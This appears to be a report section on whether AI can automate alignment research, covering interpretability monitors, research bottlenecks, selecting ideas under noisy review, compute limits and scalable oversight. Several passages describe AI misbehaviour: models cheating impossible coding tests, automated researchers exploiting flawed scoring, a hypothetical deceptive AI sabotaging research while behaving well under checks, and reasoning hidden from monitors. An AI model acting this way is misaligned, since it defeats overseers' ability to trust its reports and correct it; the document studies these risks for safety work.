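Researchers who can't solve a problem can change their goal instead of waiting for the missing concept. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full explanation of neural networks, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. Over the past year, the team has shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

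A complete account of a model's internal activity proved difficult, but translating that activity into text is turning out to be feasible. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, although Lindsey says that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are also becoming more necessary, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so reading its written reasoning may catch less. Google DeepMind's team made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes it as a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly.

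This is good evidence that researchers can do useful work even when a concept is missing. It also makes the work easier to automate, because researchers can score a monitor by how many planted misbehaviours it catches, and AI agents have shown they can raise a score. Nobody has a comparable score for how completely someone has explained a network.

Researchers mainly lose the hope of general assurance. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that an influential 2021 paper expressed the hope that reverse-engineering might reveal safety problems in powerful models before anyone built them. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped that looking inside models would let researchers systematically block all jailbreaks and establish what dangerous knowledge a model has. A monitor that catches most misbehaviour in current models does neither.

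The second of those hopes still matters in practice. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget hazardous information. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They found this by studying individual neurons, which they also used to help find hidden behaviours in other models. These results and Cammarata's essay suggest that networks may be easier to explain than researchers believed when they lowered their ambitions.

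Lindsey's case for the change rests partly on urgency, so it could be right even if full explanation is possible. But the easier problem can replace the original one only for some purposes. If a developer has to show that a highly capable model has no hidden aims, finding some of the aims it might have won't be enough, and they will still need to solve something like the vault problem.

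## Where would the work slow down if AI supplied the ideas?

If AI could supply as many research ideas as anyone wanted, another step would become the **bottleneck**, the step that limits the pace of the whole process. Scientists in other fields already describe a similar shift. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 41% of them had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as running experiments or collecting data.

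The survey probably includes too many frequent AI users, because the researchers recruited people through online panels. It also didn't measure whether the untested hypotheses were any good. Codreanu told Gamble that many of them seem worth considering (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026), but this is only an impression.

Most alignment experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow. Codreanu expects AI to speed up computational fields more than laboratory sciences, but computational research still needs computing power, good data and good benchmarks.

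### What a slow step costs

Suppose that AI makes a share $p$ of the work $k$ times faster, where $p$ is measured by the time the work takes now. If the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share runs 100 times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time |
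|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |

Once AI has made 80% of the work 100 times faster, speeding up that part further barely helps. Doubling the speed of the other 20% raises the overall speed-up from 4.8 times to 9.3 times. This calculation assumes that the steps happen one after another and that nobody reorganises the work. Researchers can start a second project while they wait for the first, so a field's output could grow by more than this.

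Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) includes scenarios for how much AI could speed up research. According to a Korean summary on the PyTorchKR forum, output in statistics and computer science would be about twice as high with current AI, and at most 15 to 16 times as high if AI did every step that isn't physical. The summary stresses that these figures depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. In the formula above, a ceiling of 16 would mean about 6% of the work stays as slow as it is today.

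Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial that gave 400 social scientists access to the coding agent Claude Code for two months. Over six months, the scientists with access began 14% more empirical projects than those without it, but the paper reports no increase in papers submitted or posted. A bottleneck later in the research process would produce this pattern. But six months is a short time to finish a social science paper, and the trial didn't change habits very much. For example, 42% of those with access used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group.

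### Picking the best of many ideas

More ideas help only if somebody can tell which ones are good, as with the drug candidates in Scannell and Bosley's model. Suppose again that quality follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A reviewer scores each idea and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the idea's quality plus a random error with standard deviation $s$.

The correlation between score and quality is then $1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$. If $M_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from the bell curve, the expected quality of the chosen idea is

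$$\frac{M_K}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

| Number of ideas | No error | $s = 1$ | $s = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2.65 | 1.87 | 0.84 |
| 15,000 | 3.95 | 2.79 | 1.25 |

For a reviewer with an error of 3 and 150 ideas, cutting the error to 1 helps more than increasing the number of ideas to 15,000. A reviewer with an error of 3 would need roughly 400 million ideas to do as well as a reviewer with an error of 1 does with 150.

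An error of 3 may sound extreme, but it fits what little is known about how well people judge alignment proposals. If two reviewers make independent errors of the same size, the probability that they agree on which of two ideas is better is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi} \arcsin\!\left(\frac{1}{1+s^2}\right)$$

This is 53% for $s = 3$ and 67% for $s = 1$, close to the rates at which the AI safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed before and after discussing the proposals. The rate after discussion exaggerates the improvement, though, because people who have just talked to each other no longer make independent errors.

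Averaging reviews reduces the reviewers' independent errors, but not errors they all share. If their errors are independent, nine reviewers with an error of 3 are together as accurate as one reviewer with an error of 1. If all nine review each of 150 ideas, they write 1,350 reviews and pick an idea with an expected quality of 1.87. Reviewing 15,000 ideas once each takes 15,000 reviews and leads to an idea with an expected quality of 1.25.

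This model is too optimistic because it leaves out the harm that extra ideas can do. Suppose one idea in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the test and gets a perfect score. A set of 150 ideas has a 14% chance of containing at least one such idea, while a set of 15,000 almost certainly contains several. The larger search would then nearly always select an exploit. The automated alignment researchers (AARs) in Anthropic's experiments found several such exploits, and people or monitors had to filter them out.

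### Evaluating the research and the researcher

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of deciding whether to trust a piece of research. *Output-focused* evaluation examines the research itself, and *process-focused* evaluation examines how it came about. A reader of a string theory textbook, for example, could check the equations or find out whether its authors are competent physicists. Most real evaluation mixes the two.

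When people review a colleague's research, they hardly notice that they are also using evidence about how the work was done, because that evidence is so easy to get. They usually have good reason to think the colleague is trying to find the right answer, not just to please the reviewer or pass the test. Reviewers have less reason to assume this about an AI, so they have to rely more on checking its output. Carlsmith therefore doesn't think that people who can evaluate human research can necessarily evaluate equally good research from an AI.

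Output is easiest to check when a benchmark score or another number should go up. In ordinary empirical science, people also have to judge whether an experiment was informative and how to interpret it. Those judgments are fuzzier, but scientists have a good record of making them, since further experiments settle many disagreements. Conceptual research lacks this check, and Carlsmith considers the human record in fields such as philosophy and futurism fairly weak. Alignment researchers already disagree about which human work in their field is good, so a company that wants AI to match "the best human experts" must first decide who those experts are.

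Checking the process means predicting whether an AI's good work will generalise from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. People can study its behaviour in many settings or examine its internals with interpretability tools. Carlsmith also mentions training an AI to imitate a trusted researcher so closely that people would trust it on questions they can't check, though perhaps no researcher has written enough for this to work. A deceptive AI would make both its output and the process harder to evaluate, because it could deliberately sabotage its research and behave well whenever it expected a check.

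An AI that games tests or flatters its users is also bad at making AI more capable, so companies have a commercial reason to fix these problems. Carlsmith finds this reassuring up to a point. But mistakes in alignment could do far more harm than mistakes in capabilities research, and the fixes might come only after AI has begun to accelerate its own development, when little time is left to use them.

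### Errors that nobody notices

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no AI tries to sabotage it. They are concerned about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. These tasks are similar to what we have called hard-to-check work.

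In their account, the research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is pursuing a hidden goal. Someone has to decide what each test result implies about that probability and then combine the evidence.

Combining evidence from many papers is hard when they share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model is safe but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. As a rough illustration, suppose each result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't, and that the odds start out even. Ten independent results would bring the odds of safety to 1,024 to 1. If all ten repeat the same evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1. An assessment that treated them as independent would then be far too confident, even if every paper were correct.

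Human researchers make mistakes of this sort too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that those of AI will be harder to find:

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Some mistakes won't look human. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" where the model it is testing can see it, which gives the test away.
- Copies of the same model share the same blind spots.
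- Reviewers with a huge amount of work to get through will hurry.
- A solution may depend on concepts that people can't follow.

An AI that invented a new concept would supply what sceptics of recombination say is missing, but people would find its work harder to check than a new arrangement of familiar ideas.

Other sciences often correct their mistakes as research continues. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake if it leads a company to deploy a dangerous model.

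There is little direct evidence for this argument so far. Bowkis and colleagues cite, for example, the finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, but people caught it doing so. The argument is also weaker for mistakes that show up in current models, as is Wentworth's argument about slop.

### Experiments that take compute and time

Even a perfect judge of research has to wait for experimental results. Experiments on AI models use computing power (compute), and the largest use a great deal. Whether a shortage of compute would hold back a large workforce of AI researchers depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Good researchers may choose more informative experiments, or learn as much from a small experiment as others do from a large one.

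Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can substitute for compute, using data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, from how much more compute the companies used per employee as wages rose relative to the price of compute. If $\sigma$ is above 1, extra labour can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, compute limits progress however much labour is added.

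Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted all research compute. It dropped to about zero when they assumed that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, which means that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) instead fits a formula to five decades of AI research:

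$$\text{research output} \propto C^{0.2} L^{0.8}$$

where $C$ is compute and $L$ is labour. The estimates are easiest to compare by asking what happens if AI increases research labour a hundredfold while compute stays the same.

| Estimate | Increase in effective research |
|---|---|
| *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* | 40 times |
| Whitfill and Wu, all research compute | 35 times |
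| Whitfill and Wu, experiments near the largest scale | none |

(The 35 assumes that labour and compute start with equal weight, and ignores any duplicated work.)

Both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates deserve caution. They had only 27 observations, one per company per year, and had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they point out, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the estimate of zero could be badly wrong. The formula with the 0.2 averages over decades in which most AI research had nothing to do with large language models.

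Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on whether compute would slow the work mixed. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest models, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small ones.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, instead estimate how strongly better AI currently speeds up AI research. They calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if each one-point gain on an index of AI capability made research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%, though they think it has been rising. Shortages of compute (for experiments or for running the AI researchers), data, or human labour for tasks AI can't do could keep it down.

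All of these estimates concern research on making AI more capable. Alignment questions vary a lot in how much compute they need. The AARs that worked on ten alignment failures could try many methods with little compute because they trained only small models. But if ordinary pre-training produced models that scheme, researchers would have to experiment with pre-training itself, which Carlsmith warns could quickly become expensive. They would also compete for compute with colleagues building the next model.

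More compute doesn't always save time. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, running many at once doesn't help. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) explain in *TasteVal* that running for longer allows more rounds of learning from results, while adding machines only allows more experiments in each round.

*TasteVal* also suggests that AI can get more out of the same compute, which is a reason for optimism. AI models and 24 human experts worked on eight AI research tasks, designing the experiments and interpreting the results while the same coding agent wrote all the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best human attempt at each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If experiments made up the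 slow 20% in the earlier example, and AI got through them 2.3 times faster, the overall speed-up would rise from 4.8 to about 10.5.

However, Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to verify. The models' final scores have also improved more slowly than their efficiency. Scores relative to the experts have doubled about every 15 months since 2023, while the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025.

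### Choosing problems and measures

Jaffe and Sherburn count picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but *TasteVal* doesn't test that skill. People chose the eight problems and wrote the scoring programs beforehand, as they did for the AARs.

A poor choice of problem wastes the work that follows, and a poor measure can do worse by making failure look like success. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of performance gap recovered, the score in the weak-to-strong experiments, which people invented and agents then tried to raise. Once agents invent the measures too, reviewers may miss the flaws in them, and every method that agents later optimise against a flawed measure will inherit its flaw. In the selection arithmetic, this is a shared error, so running more experiments with the same measure doesn't average it out.

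Scientists already let AI influence what they study. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. They often asked AI to propose what to investigate when exploring possible directions, but when developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea and asked AI to refine or evaluate it. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, most scientists reported greater ambition and broader research agendas, but about half said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

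Models also seem to leave out an important type of hypothesis. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a study in which 6,749 scientists rated AI ideas based on their own papers. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, which states that some effect doesn't exist. In alignment, "this safety technique does nothing" is the sort of hypothesis that somebody should test. People are also imperfect at choosing ideas, since the same scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new.

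Still, choosing problems needn't take many hours. The AARs worked through 1,601 methods with only ten alignment failures and a few benchmarks for each. A few people could therefore set problems for a very large number of agents, as long as they chose well.

### How much can people read?

Checking doesn't scale the same way. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Liao and colleagues found that scientists follow up on AI output after about a third of requests, and more often when the task requires more expertise. Scientists may check some of the remaining output without mentioning it in the chat, but they probably don't check all of it.

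The volume could become far greater. At ten minutes per proposal, about what the experts in Baig and colleagues' study spent, one person would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, to read 15,000 ideas. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level in AI research at today's running costs, one leading company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. If 1,000 people supervised one million of these AI researchers, each AI's work would get 2.4 minutes of attention in a 40-hour week. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders, and also raises concerns about how to keep peer review functioning.

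People don't have to approve every step, though. Carlsmith suggests that automated research could continue while people evaluate it and step in only when they find a problem. In that case people wouldn't slow the research down, but they would have to find the problems in time.

Bowkis and colleagues propose reducing how much people have to read. Agents would periodically condense a large body of research into a few new pieces of work, designed to be as informative as possible. Researchers would score these pieces by giving only them to a separate agent and measuring how well it predicted the conclusions of the original research. But if a mistake ran through the original research, the condensed version could repeat it and still score well.

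### Can AI do the judging?

If human attention is scarce, AI could judge ideas as well as propose them. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes predict more accurately than people which research ideas will work, and Codreanu is optimistic that AI could help laboratories rank hypotheses by feasibility, novelty and expected value. Using an AI judge is not circular when experiments can eventually test its predictions, because people can compare the predictions with the results and stop using the judge if it does badly.

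People can also train an AI judge on human ratings. Evans reports that ordinary model judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, but that a fairly small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than leading models and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. Such a judge could apply the scientists' taste to thousands of ideas. It would also learn any errors they share, such as favouring ideas like their own, so it can reduce only the random part of the error in the selection arithmetic.

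For harder questions, researchers hope to use *scalable oversight*, in which AI helps people evaluate work that they couldn't evaluate alone. For example, an AI could break a large question into smaller ones, or two AIs could debate until their disagreement comes down to a point that a person can settle. Carlsmith doubts that a team of ordinary crowdworkers could evaluate new string theory research this way. But alignment research at the level of the best human experts is much easier to evaluate than work far beyond that level, and the judges would be experts themselves.

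Bowkis and colleagues also argue that some of the smaller questions still need difficult judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model can teach us about a real one. They add that existing methods have no good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are correlated, as in the example of the ten papers.

People who rely on an AI to judge hard-to-check work need evidence that it judges such work well, and their reasoning is circular if they have no independent way to check it. They can't compare its verdicts with the right answers, because they don't know them. A second AI would need checking too, and if both are copies of the same model, they will probably miss the same errors. People could rely on the first AI's good record on easier questions, but they would be assuming that its skill carries over to harder ones, which is also hard to check.

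Researchers can reduce this circularity. Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first, because people can check it best, and then using it to run large numbers of experiments on oversight methods, generalisation and interpretability. Better oversight methods would then help with conceptual research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on questions that someone can already answer. For example, non-experts could use AI to evaluate research that only experts can judge, and then see whether the experts agree. Another test could use research problems that people solved after the model's training cutoff.

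If a method repeatedly helped non-experts reach the experts' answers, it would be reasonable to trust it more on problems too hard for the experts. But nobody can test it on those problems, because the test would need a reviewer who already knows the answers.
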